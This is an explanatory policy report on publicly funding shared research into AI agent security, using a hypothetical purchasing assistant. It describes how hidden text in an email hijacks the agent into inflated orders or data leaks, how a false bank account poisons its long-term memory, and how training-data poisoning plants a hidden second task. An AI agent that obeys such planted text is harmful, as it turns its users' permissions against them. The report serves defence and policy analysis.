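# Government funding of shared research on the security of AI agents

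## How AI agents are attacked, and why the damage crosses company lines

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, often with a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Companies use agents to write code, fill in forms and search the web. Because an agent acts on what it reads, an outsider can sometimes take it over by putting text where the agent will read it. The field of AI agent security studies how this happens and how to prevent or contain it. Government funding of shared research in this field pays for work that many companies can use, rather than the work each company does for its own product.

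The argument for government funding of shared research on agent security is fairly new. In *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study for the American think tank R Street, Wong and Saade (2025) urged Congress to invest in research on agents and cybersecurity. They wrote that private companies have strong incentives to secure their own products, but that several of the risks span products from different companies and no one is clearly responsible for them. Whether this is true depends on how the attacks work and which companies' parts of the system they pass through.

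### The parts of an agent

Wong and Saade note that no definition of an agent is generally accepted. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a workable official definition. Under it, an agent system must have at least one generative AI model and scaffolding, which is the software around the model that lets it use tools.

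The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software builds the model's input, receives its output and runs any tool the output names. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches a mailbox or creates a purchase order. Memory is data the software saves during or after a task and consults in later ones. Permissions are what the agent's accounts and access keys allow it to do.

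A person must read each of a chatbot's answers to use it, which acts as a safeguard. An agent may take many actions before anyone looks, and it takes in web pages, files and messages that no person selected. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to CAISI from the Center for a New American Security, draws this comparison and adds that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. An in-house coding agent that only trusted staff can instruct has few openings for an attacker, while a customer-facing agent with web access and a mailbox has many. Security therefore depends on the whole system, including who can instruct the agent and what it can access, and the model's developer controls only part of that system.

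A hypothetical manufacturer uses a purchasing assistant that reads suppliers' emails, compares offers, places orders and prepares payments. Firm A built the assistant largely from other firms' products.

| Part | Who supplies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software and tools | Firm A | Builds each input for the model and runs the tools that the model selects |
| Model | Firm B | Produces the plan and each next action |
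| Memory store | Firm C | Keeps supplier details and preferences between tasks |
| Email connector | Firm D | Fetches messages from the mailbox and sends replies |
| Permissions | The manufacturer | Open the mailbox, the ordering system and, up to a limit, payments |

Firms A and B are developers. The deployer is whoever puts the assistant to use for customers or staff. This may be firm A, if it runs the assistant as a service, or the manufacturer.

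### Hijacking the assistant by email

Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and order brackets from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. One message comes from a known supplier's address, but an attacker wrote it after breaking into the supplier's mailbox. It looks like an ordinary quotation, but it contains text, hidden from human readers, that directs the assistant to a different task.

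Firm D's connector fetches the message, as it does every message. Firm A's software then combines its own standing instructions, the buyer's request and the text of the email into a single input for Firm B's model, which chooses the next action. If the model follows the hidden text instead of the buyer's request, the attacker determines that action, which might be placing an order at an inflated price or emailing the manufacturer's price list to a stranger. Firm A's software carries it out with the permissions that the manufacturer granted, and the ordering system receives a valid request from an authorised account.

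Placing the text in the email is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never has access to the assistant. If the assistant then pursues the attacker's task instead of the buyer's, it has been hijacked, which is known as agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces both to the single input, in which current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions with outside data. An attacker exploits the missing boundary between the two with an email, file or website that resembles normal working material.

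The amount of harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions. CAISI's staff added three kinds of hostile task to AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich. The tasks were to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and write a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent, which ran on a model from late 2024, often carried out these tasks, though success rates in such tests vary widely with the attack and the task.

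### Why the model does not separate data from instructions

Engineers found a cure for a similar confusion in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop this by setting the command in advance, so the database never interprets the visitor's entry as part of it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns security staff not to expect the same cure for language models. A model predicts each token, or fragment of text, from all those before it. Firm A can put markers around the supplier's email and add an instruction to treat the contents as data, but these are also tokens, so they make a successful injection less likely without ruling it out.

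David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix for language models, and he advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

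Research on the models partly supports him. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Rewording the prompts, optimising them automatically and further training all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

A later design addresses the problem inside the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies an orthogonal rotation to the embeddings of data tokens only, an embedding being the list of numbers by which a model represents a token. The same word then has one representation as an instruction and another as data, and the rotation adds no parameters. The paper reports much better separation of instructions from data without loss of performance, and more resistance on prompt injection benchmarks even without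 dedicated safety training. "Inherently" may thus be too strong a word to apply to every future model. But greater resistance is still some way from immunity, and in the purchasing example firm A's software would have to label the email correctly as data before firm B's model could treat it differently.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop one kind of attack. An email that gives a wrong bank account in ordinary business prose contains no instruction for the model to ignore, only false data.

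### Poisoning the assistant's memory

In March the manufacturer receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and mentions a new bank account. No payment is due, but firm A has configured the assistant to retain useful facts about suppliers, so the assistant writes the account number to firm C's store. The session ends and the buyer deletes the email. Five weeks later the real supplier sends an invoice and the buyer asks the assistant to pay it. Firm A's software looks up the supplier in the store and adds the result to the model's input. The assistant then prepares a payment to the attacker, even though that day's mail contains no hostile text.

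Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which later sessions consult. They identify four channels through which an entry reaches the long-term store:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing policy has the agent keep whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies. The false bank detail came in this way.
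- The software condenses a long history into a summary. An attacker can exploit this by repetition, because a claim that recurs looks important.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. A poisoned procedure can do more harm than a poisoned fact, since it directs later actions step by step.

Current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from once it is in the store. The assistant received the email as a message from outside, but it retrieves the stored account number as part of its own background knowledge. Dash and colleagues add that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas a prompt injection has to be in the model's input every time it is to have an effect.

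Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the mechanism in two equations. Let *M*ₜ be the state of the memory after session *t*, *τ*ₜ the record of that session and *x*ₜ the user's request. At the end of each session the system updates its memory:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

At the start of each session it retrieves some context *c*ₜ, which it joins to the request:

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

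*U* and *ρ* stand for whatever methods a given product uses to write to memory and retrieve from it. The attacker alters one item that the agent reads in one session. That item is part of the session's record, so *U* can carry it into memory. Each later state of the memory builds on the one before, so the item can stay there until something removes or overwrites it, and it returns whenever *ρ* selects it, with no further action by the attacker. A poisoned entry that *ρ* never selects does no damage, which is one reason the harm varies so much between products. All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were susceptible to some degree.

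The false account number can also spread to other entries. When the assistant pays the wrong account, the software may store the payment record, which includes that number, as a new entry. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original entry persistence and the spread of its false information to new or rewritten entries propagation. After propagation, the manufacturer can delete the March entry and still have a poisoned store, because the false number remains in what looks like a legitimate payment history.

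Attempts to plant favourable entries in the memories of AI assistants already occur outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. They usually used a button that offered to summarise a page and opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft does not say how many attempts worked, but notes that the effect differed between assistants and changed as their makers added protections. Biased recommendations are less serious than stolen payments, but the links targeted assistants from several competing companies, and free tools for making them were available.

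### Two meanings of "model hijacking"

Policy papers often describe these attacks more loosely. R Street, for example, lists "model hijacking" next to memory poisoning among the risks without a clear owner. It apparently uses the term for any takeover of a model or agent, but machine-learning researchers already use it for something else.

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced the term "model hijacking" in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* to describe an attack on training data. The attacker slips doctored samples into the data someone else will use to train an image classifier. The finished classifier does its intended job as well as it would have without them, but also does a second job for the attacker. A separate network hides the samples by making images for the second job look like the owner's normal training images. In one test, a classifier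 of celebrity photographs also learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, with no loss on its original task. The attacker can use a model that somebody else pays to run, and the owner may take the blame if the second job is illegal. Later work such as *CAMH* (2024) uses the term in the same way.

In the purchasing example, an attack of that sort would happen before firm B released its model, and the attacker would need a way into the training data. The supplier's email does not change the model. The two problems need different experts and remedies, so a call for proposals on "model hijacking" may attract applications that have little to do with each other. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* uses "model poisoning" for attacks during training and "agent hijacking" for attacks during deployment. "Agent hijacking" would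 be the clearer term for a funder interested in attacks like the email.

### How the damage reaches other companies

Even inside one product, an attack passes through several companies' work. An agent's security depends on model developers, deployers and users, among others, each with a different role, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). In the case of the false bank detail, firm D delivered a message that really had arrived, and firm C stored what it received. Firm B's model produced a reasonable next step from its input, and firm A's software ran an action that the manufacturer had allowed. Each firm could inspect its own part and find nothing broken. This is a cross-cutting risk, which arises from parts supplied by several parties, so none of them can remove it alone. Which firm should have prevented the loss is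 a separate question.

After an attack, it is also hard to find what went wrong and fix it. Hayum and colleagues observe that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, correct them and test the repair. An agent's behaviour, by contrast, arises from billions of parameters. Its output when compromised may look much like its normal output, and a repair that works in one context may fail in another.

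The damage can then spread to agents that the manufacturer neither owns nor chose. Its assistant sends orders to suppliers, and some suppliers read them with sales agents built by firms that have no connection to A, B, C or D. If the hijacked assistant copies the hostile text into an order, the supplier's agent reads it just as the assistant read the original email. The damage can also spread through a shared store. If the manufacturer's accounts department runs an agent from another vendor on the same supplier records in firm C's store, that agent picks up the false account number without seeing the email.

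An agent that receives a message can do little to protect itself by checking the sender. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard for messages between agents, secures the channel and confirms that a message is authentic, but Hayum and colleagues point out that it carries no information about the sender's model or provider, or how the sender was built. A message from a hijacked assistant would pass as authentic because it does come from that assistant.

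The speed of the spread is much less certain. Hayum and colleagues cite a simulation by Gu and colleagues, known as Agent Smith, in which hostile content in one agent's memory reached every agent in a network of a million after 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one exchanges, but they concede that real deployments are less uniform. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, liken such attacks to computer worms and call the evidence preliminary. They say more firmly that in a loose network of different agents it is difficult to locate the component that failed and to attribute responsibility, and that both difficulties delay recovery. To their knowledge, as of early 2025, developers ran security tests only on individual systems, which would miss problems that appear only when agents from different companies interact.

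### Security of agents and AI for cyber defence

Public budgets can easily mix research on protecting agents with research that uses agents to protect something else. Wong and Saade cover both in one study, describing how agents can watch a network for weaknesses, speed up incident response and relieve short-staffed security teams, and also how agents themselves can be attacked. Their recommendation to Congress concerns the "intersection" of agentic AI and cybersecurity. Money budgeted in those words could all be spent on a system that sorts phishing reports, which would leave the purchasing assistant as exposed as before.

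CAISI set a narrower scope in its request for information. It asked about the security of agents whose actions change something outside themselves, and excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It still included threats beyond hijacking and poisoning, such as backdoors deliberately built into a model and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with.

Some projects involve both the security of agents and cyber defence. A defensive agent that examines phishing emails constantly reads text written by attackers, who may try to hijack it. Work to prevent that is research on the security of agents, while work to make the same agent catch more phishing is cyber defence. It helps to ask whether each proposal would protect the agent or the network it guards. The answer also affects the case for public money, because companies already sell agents for cyber defence. In the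 spring of 2025, Wong and Saade named products from Microsoft, Exabeam, Cymulate and Oleria.

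## Finding out who is responsible for a shared risk

Wong and Saade see no clearly defined ownership or liability for three risks: model hijacking, memory poisoning and emergent multi-agent behaviour. Emergent behaviour arises when agents interact, without anyone having designed it into any of them. Wong and Saade see a "limited but essential" federal role in addressing such risks. Congress would pay for foundational research through competitive grants, interdisciplinary research hubs and public-private partnerships, and the government would make sure the main findings became public. The research would include adversarial testing, agent-specific risk models, and evaluations of how well features such as memory withstand attack.

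The proposal rests on the claim about ownership, but Wong and Saade offer little evidence for it, citing only an IBM article on the ethics and governance of agentic AI. The claim also combines the question of who should fix a weakness with the question of who is liable for it. A company may be the obvious one to fix a weakness and still owe nothing when it fails to, or it may owe damages for a weakness that it had no means of fixing. Elsewhere in the study, Wong and Saade leave organisations to assign responsibility themselves, under voluntary guidelines for each sector.

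### Five questions to ask of each risk

A programme designer can test the claim by asking five questions about each risk:

1. Who can cause it? Name the attacker, if there is one, and every party whose decisions the attack depends on.
2. Who can prevent it? For each party, name a change that it could make without anyone's help, and find out whether the change would stop the harm or only make it rarer.
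3. Who can see it? List the records each party keeps, and check whether they would reveal the problem at the time or let an investigator reconstruct it later.
4. Who bears the loss? Follow the money on the day of the failure, before anyone has claimed compensation.
5. Who is legally liable? Answer for one jurisdiction and one kind of loss at a time, starting with the contracts.

The questions can only be answered for a specific sequence of events. "Memory poisoning" covers too many cases for one party to be responsible for all of them, but when a false account number arrives by email and redirects a payment five weeks later, the parties that handled it are known. Each answer should rest on something a sceptic could inspect, such as a test result, a sample log, a contract clause or a statute. A cell in the table stays empty if nobody can supply an answer, and is marked as disputed if the parties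 would give different answers.

The designer then compares the answers. If a company could prevent the harm but bears none of the loss, it has no reason to act, and more research will not change that. A company may instead bear the loss but be unable to see the attack, in which case it needs records that someone else holds. Research is the obvious remedy only when nobody knows how to prevent or detect the harm.

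### The answers for the purchasing assistant

Two of the three incidents in the table below are familiar: the email with hidden text that makes the assistant place an order at an inflated price, and the false bank account number in its memory. The third, emergent behaviour, needs a new example because it involves no attack. Suppose brackets are running low and the assistant asks five suppliers for quotations. The suppliers' sales agents take the burst of requests as a sign of scarcity and raise their prices. The assistant has instructions to buy ahead of price rises, so it orders more, and the sales agents raise their prices again. The manufacturer ends up with two years' supply of expensive brackets, even though every agent followed its owner's instructions.

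| Question | Hijacked order | False bank account | Ordering spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause it? | An attacker with access to a supplier's mailbox | An attacker who can email the manufacturer | Empty: no party causes it alone |
| Who can prevent it? | Firm B can make it rarer; firm A and the manufacturer can block the order | Firm A, by holding back unconfirmed bank details; the manufacturer, by confirming them with the supplier | Disputed: the manufacturer can cap its orders, but nobody controls all the agents |
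| Who can see it? | Firm A, if it logs inputs and actions | Empty, unless firm A records where each entry came from | Empty: each company sees its own agent's side |
| Who bears the loss at first? | The manufacturer | Disputed between the manufacturer and the supplier | The manufacturer |
| Who is legally liable? | The attacker; disputed between the manufacturer and firm A | The attacker; disputed among the manufacturer, the supplier and firm A | Disputed: the orders probably bind the manufacturer, with no clear claim against anyone else |

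The hijacked order fits Wong and Saade's description least well. No company can yet remove the weakness in the model that allows the injection, but at least two could have prevented the loss. Firm A could have required a person to approve unusual orders, and the manufacturer could have restricted the assistant to approved suppliers and a price range.

In the false bank account case, the attack is hard to detect. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its response to CAISI's request for information, the defences ran at the wrong time, since they checked the email and let it through weeks before the payment. Firm C has the account number but not the email, and firm D may have a record of the email but not know what the assistant did with it. Anthropic adds that an agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as established. An investigator who finds only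 the wrong account number may be unable to tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake, and so who caused the loss.

The payment is easier to prevent. Companies already guard against invoice fraud by ringing a supplier on a known number before they accept new bank details, and the manufacturer could keep that rule when it hands the work to an assistant. Many poisoned entries can't be checked with an outside source in this way. If an attacker plants the claim that one supplier is unusually reliable, the manufacturer has nobody to ring to confirm it, and may never notice that its orders have shifted toward that supplier.

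The ordering spiral comes closest to being a risk that nobody is responsible for. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) argues that nobody can trace such effects to the compromise of a single agent, and that monitoring agents one by one inherently misses them. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents did things no designer intended, such as founding a "religion". A social network is very different from companies trading under contract, so the case is better evidence that such behaviour can occur than that it will cost businesses money.

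A spiral might not count as a security incident. Anthropic points out that the definition used by US federal agencies covers events that occur "without lawful authority", and an agent that does harm within its permissions arguably has that authority. An incident team using that definition would have no reason to investigate.

The result also depends on what "model hijacking" means. Machine-learning researchers gave that name to an attack on training data. If Wong and Saade had meant that attack, it would be fairly clear who could prevent it, since firm B chooses the data. Their claim therefore holds well for emergent behaviour, partly for memory poisoning and least for the hijacking of agents.

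The table also goes out of date. According to Anthropic, the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change the tool's behavior after a customer has approved it, and the agent cannot detect the change. Firm D's connector could be harmless when the manufacturer signs the contract and start leaking messages a year later. A tool installed on the customer's own machines stays at a version that the customer can inspect. Anyone who fills in the table should date it and review it when a supplier or its product changes.

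### Does "shared responsibility" assign any duties?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The paper describes agent security as a responsibility shared by five groups and calls the software around the model the "harness".

| Group | In the purchasing example | What the Forum expects of it |
|---|---|---|
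| Developers | Firm B | Can anticipate likely uses, assess general risks and help others with safeguards; still have work to do against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers | Firm A or the manufacturer | Can confine the agent, limit its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs |
| Tool and harness providers | Firms A, C and D | A definition, but no task |
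| Third parties the agent deals with | The suppliers | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has |
| Users | The manufacturer and its buyers | Decide what the agent is for and what it may do |

The brief mostly uses the verbs "can" and "may", so a deployer that keeps no audit log has not broken any commitment. It could reply that a log was not appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum presents the brief as a preliminary overview, and it would be unfair to read it as a contract. But the brief assigns no responsibility to tool and harness providers, which is odd given the Forum's own reasoning. The Forum describes the harness as a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement because every action passes through it, and says the harness also manages memory. The company that supplies the harness could therefore do the most to make an attack visible.

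Another reason firm A's position is unclear is that the Forum describes developers in two ways. It first defines them as those who build the agent "or its underlying system", which includes firm A. A few lines later it describes them as responsible for the underlying models, which covers only firm B. Under the narrower description, firm A is a harness provider with no security tasks, unless it also runs the assistant as a service, which would make it a deployer. Whether firm A has any security tasks would then depend on the commercial arrangement, even though the software is the same.

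Shared responsibility can be much more definite than this. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, uses the same phrase, but its customers can look up who is responsible for what before they sign. Amazon maintains the physical machines and the software that divides them into virtual servers, and a customer who rents a virtual server installs the security updates for its operating system. If someone breaks in through a flaw that an update would have fixed, it is clear that installing the update was the customer's job.

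The Frontier Model Forum offers a good principle for a similar list, which is that guidance should address each actor about the layers it directly controls. For the purchasing assistant, this would mean that firm A must log what enters the model and the memory, firm C must keep a label of origin with each entry, and the manufacturer must set payment limits. Until someone writes such a list, duties for the harness and the memory store, where the poisoned account number was hardest to see, will remain scattered under the phrase "shared responsibility".

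### How developers and deployers divided the work

CAISI's request for information gave both sides a chance to say how they would divide responsibility. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals commented, but *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, puts the number of substantive comments at a little over 80.

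Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells agents built on them, divided the work between model developers and deployers in March, much as the Forum did three months later. It said developers still have to make models more robust, and deployers can apply established practices such as confinement, limited access and audit logs. It also argued that the harness and the environment in which the agent runs determine how much damage a failure does, and that security must not depend on a model behaving perfectly. This is sound engineering and agrees with the British security advice to design for a model that can be confused. It also suits a model developer, because it directs attention to the customer's settings after an attack. But Anthropic's interests are mixed, since it supplies the harness and permission controls for its own agents.

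According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum all took a similar view of the controls and wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. In the purchasing example, firm A or the manufacturer would have to supply that layer, but they might not know how. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) conceded significant gaps in the guidance on giving agents access to tools and on secure interaction between agents. Anthropic listed questions about delegation that companies in regulated industries were already asking, such as which permissions a second agent inherits when a first one passes it a task. An instruction to limit access is of little use to a deployer who cannot find out which permissions the second agent will have.

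Organisations that use agents put more weight on information. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association asked for "nutrition label" documentation and guides to secure integration. They wanted banks to know which automated system is acting, what it is allowed to do and what records exist if something goes wrong. Kotz, summarising the filings of two coalitions on cybersecurity and digital identity, writes that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility after a failure, and that the records must separate what a person intended from what the agent did. A deployer cannot do this alone if the supplier of the harness keeps the logs.

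Nearly everyone favours clear responsibility in principle. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, did not want responsibility for security "diffused across complex supply chains", and BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation schemes, asked for clearly defined responsibility across the AI supply chain. Support is weaker for letting a government body decide who is responsible for what. In an earlier consultation on NIST's general framework for AI risk, the software association BSA asked the agency to avoid "any bright lines" on who does what, because the right division depends on how far a deployer customises or retrains the model.

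BSA's argument has some force for the purchasing assistant. If the manufacturer writes its own rule about which facts the assistant should remember, it has made it possible for the assistant to remember the false account number, and firm A can fairly say so. But this supports dividing responsibility according to who controls each setting, not waiting until after a loss to divide it.

The filings also weaken one possible reading of Wong and Saade's claim, namely that companies have little commercial reason to deal with shared risks. In the official overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that security concerns hold back the adoption of agents, so a seller who could demonstrate security should win customers. Anthropic says that market incentives are broadly aligned with better security, because large and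 regulated customers insist on guarantees. It also says that the market for connected tools rewards companies for "shipping fast and connecting broadly". These claims can both be true, because customers differ. A bank can refuse to buy an agent until it sees the logs, while a small manufacturer buys what is on offer, and neither chose the agents its suppliers use.

### Liability in the European Union

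The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, directly addresses products that combine parts from several companies. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and makes its maker liable for damage caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless.

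Several of its provisions would help the victim of a cross-cutting failure:

- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, if the latter had the component built in or connected to it.
- When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to settle the shares.
- A company's liability does not shrink because an outsider, such as an attacker who exploited the defect, contributed to the damage.
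- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that it is likely.

A victim would therefore not need to work out whether firm A's software or firm B's model was at fault. The manufacturer in the example could not use these rules, because only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, or property and data used exclusively for professional purposes. A family whose household agent deleted its photographs after a hijacking could have a claim. A private person whose agent sent money to a thief would probably fail, because the loss is purely financial.

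The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have gone further. It would have made fault-based claims easier through disclosure duties for high-risk systems and a presumption, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It would have covered any type of victim, including companies, and any type of damage that national law recognises, including financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A business that loses money through an agent therefore relies on its contracts and the tort law of the member state concerned, under the ordinary rules of proof.

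### Liability in the United States

No general federal statute determines who pays when an AI agent fails, so the answer comes mainly from state contract and tort law. Mallah argues that tort, consumer protection and computer fraud statutes already make developers and deployers liable for harm their systems cause, and that the authorities need only say so. He also expects companies to adopt security practices once failure clearly exposes them to legal claims, which is plausible. But his view of existing law is too confident when the harmed party is a business that has lost money, as the purchasing assistant example shows.

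Contract law tends to leave the loss with the manufacturer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in nearly every state, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A supplier who accepted the inflated or excessive order in good faith can therefore probably hold the manufacturer to it. The manufacturer could try to recover the loss from firm A, but software contracts commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages, and courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. The manufacturer may have no contract with firms B, C and D.

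Tort law offers only a narrow way around these terms. In most states, the economic loss rule bars or restricts negligence claims for purely financial harm. Strict product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property, and courts disagree on whether software is a product. Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault. Mallah also notes an Ohio bill, still under consideration when he wrote in March 2026, that would place liability on developers, manufacturers and owners and stop them from using underfunded subsidiaries to avoid it.

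The false bank account has a close precedent that did not involve AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and sent payment instructions to the buyer, another dealer, which wired about $736,000 to the hacker. The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again. A federal appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care and to divide the loss accordingly. A court that followed this approach would ask whether the supplier had secured its mailbox and whether the manufacturer should have confirmed the account number. It would also have to decide what ordinary care means for a company whose assistant remembers bank details, with no established practice as a guide.

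### Which gaps research could close

Some of the cells are empty because of a lack of knowledge. Dash and colleagues found no robust way to track where a memory entry came from, so firm A could not give the manufacturer a reliable history of the false account number even if it wanted to. Mallah knows of no validated method to predict harmful coordination among agents, such as the ordering spiral, or to detect it as it happens. A contract could require firm A to detect it, but the firm would have no validated way to do so. Wong and Saade's case for research is strong where such methods are missing.

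Other gaps are failures to agree on terms. Firm A can use existing technology to keep logs, hand them over after a loss and warn its customers when a connector changes. The manufacturer can ask for all this in the contract, along with a clause on who pays for a hijacked order. A research grant would not improve the manufacturer's bargaining position, though a standard contract drafted for smaller buyers might. Research does help when the parties want to agree but have no standard measure to write into the contract. Anthropic notes that deployers in regulated sectors have no standardised way to evaluate how exposed their own uses are to prompt injection. Without one, a court would have very little basis for enforcing a clause that promises "adequate resistance".

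Contracts cannot cover everyone. If the hijacked assistant passes hostile text to a supplier's sales agent, the supplier has no agreement with firms A to D, and none of them has to tell the supplier what happened. Companies also always have a reason to keep quiet about incidents, as Mallah observes, and no single organisation sees the overall pattern. He concludes that reporting has to be mandatory. A research programme can study the reports it receives, but only a legislature or a regulator can compel companies to make them.

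A rule can sometimes prevent a loss even if the technical problem remains unsolved. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer, and a bank that fails to check may have to refund money sent to the wrong account as a result. The check would probably flag the attacker's account whether the false number came from a forged letter or from an assistant's poisoned memory, but it would prevent the loss only if the assistant stopped at the warning or passed it on to a person. A funder considering research on poisoned payment details should first compare it with this kind of remedy, and may find that the money would do more good if spent on research into poisoned entries that no bank or supplier can check.

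Research can also change liability without a new statute. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a published NIST standard for agents, although voluntary, would become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases and would be incorporated into federal procurement and insurance terms. If public research showed that labeling each memory entry with its origin prevents most false payments at low cost, and NIST adopted the practice, a company that didn't use such labels would find it harder to argue that it had taken ordinary care. The same standard could burden small developers if it were designed around the resources of the largest ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one filing, from the App Association, that raised this danger directly.

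## Deciding what public money should pay for

Companies pay for a great deal of research themselves, so a gap in knowledge is not enough to justify public funding. The usual economic argument for it is that some research is a public good, meaning that one firm can use a result without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep others from using it. Each firm then hopes that another will pay. Whether this argument applies to agent security depends on how the gains are spread and whether the firms could organise the work among themselves.

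### Ten firms and one test suite

Suppose ten firms sell AI purchasing assistants, and each spends £1m on its own tests for agent hijacking. A shared test suite could replace all ten sets of tests and would cost £4m to build. No firm will build it alone, because it would pay £4m to save £1m. Together the ten would save £10m, which is £6m more than the suite costs. A government would secure that gain by paying for the suite and opening it to everyone.

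The case for public funding is weaker if some of the firms can form a consortium. The figures in the table apply if the members share the cost equally and anyone may use the finished suite.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4m | −£3m | £1m |
| 3 | £1.33m | −£0.33m | £1m |
| 4 | £1m | £0 | £1m |
| 5 | £0.8m | £0.2m | £1m |
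| 10 | £0.4m | £0.6m | (none left) |

If four firms split the cost of the suite they break even, and if five do they come out ahead, so five could build it with no public money. All ten firms would still save £1m each, and a grant would change only who paid. But a firm outside the consortium gains £1m while a member gains £0.2m, so every firm has a reason to wait for the others. A consortium of all ten could break up for the same reason, since any member can leave and save £0.4m while the other nine carry on. A consortium of five may be more stable, because if one firm left, the other four would only break even and might give up.

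If one of the ten firms would save £5m and the other nine would share the remaining £5m of savings, that firm has reason to build the suite alone. A few very large developers dominate AI, so assuming ten equal firms makes the case for public funding look stronger than it is.

The cost of organising reduces the gain, and would eliminate it if each of five members spent £0.2m on negotiations. The America First Policy Institute writes that fear of antitrust law deters leading AI developers from collaborating on security research, and suggests that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that such work is lawful. Guidance costs far less than £4m, so an official should find out whether it would be enough before paying for the suite.

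Even a working consortium may fund too little research. Suppose another £1m would extend the suite to memory poisoning and save each of the ten firms a further £0.15m. The extension would save the ten firms £1.5m in total, but it would save the five members only £0.75m, less than its cost, so they leave it out. A public contribution of a little over £0.25m would make it worth funding for them. The members also have little reason to count benefits outside the industry, such as those to a supplier whose sales agent reads hostile text from a hijacked assistant.

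All these results depend on the assumption that each firm saves £1m. Firms have reason to overstate that figure when the government may pay and to understate it when asked to contribute, so their current testing budgets are better evidence than their estimates. The government must also decide whose savings count. If six of the ten firms are foreign, the domestic savings are £4m, the same as the cost of the suite.

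### The case for funding security research

Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes the problems companies will fix on their own from those they will neglect. Companies will fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to liability, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. They are less likely to pay for fundamental research on unexpected model behaviour, which brings little immediate revenue, or for defences against hostile states, which take years to develop. Kraprayoon also expects failures in interactions between agents to go unmanaged, because liability for them is unclear.

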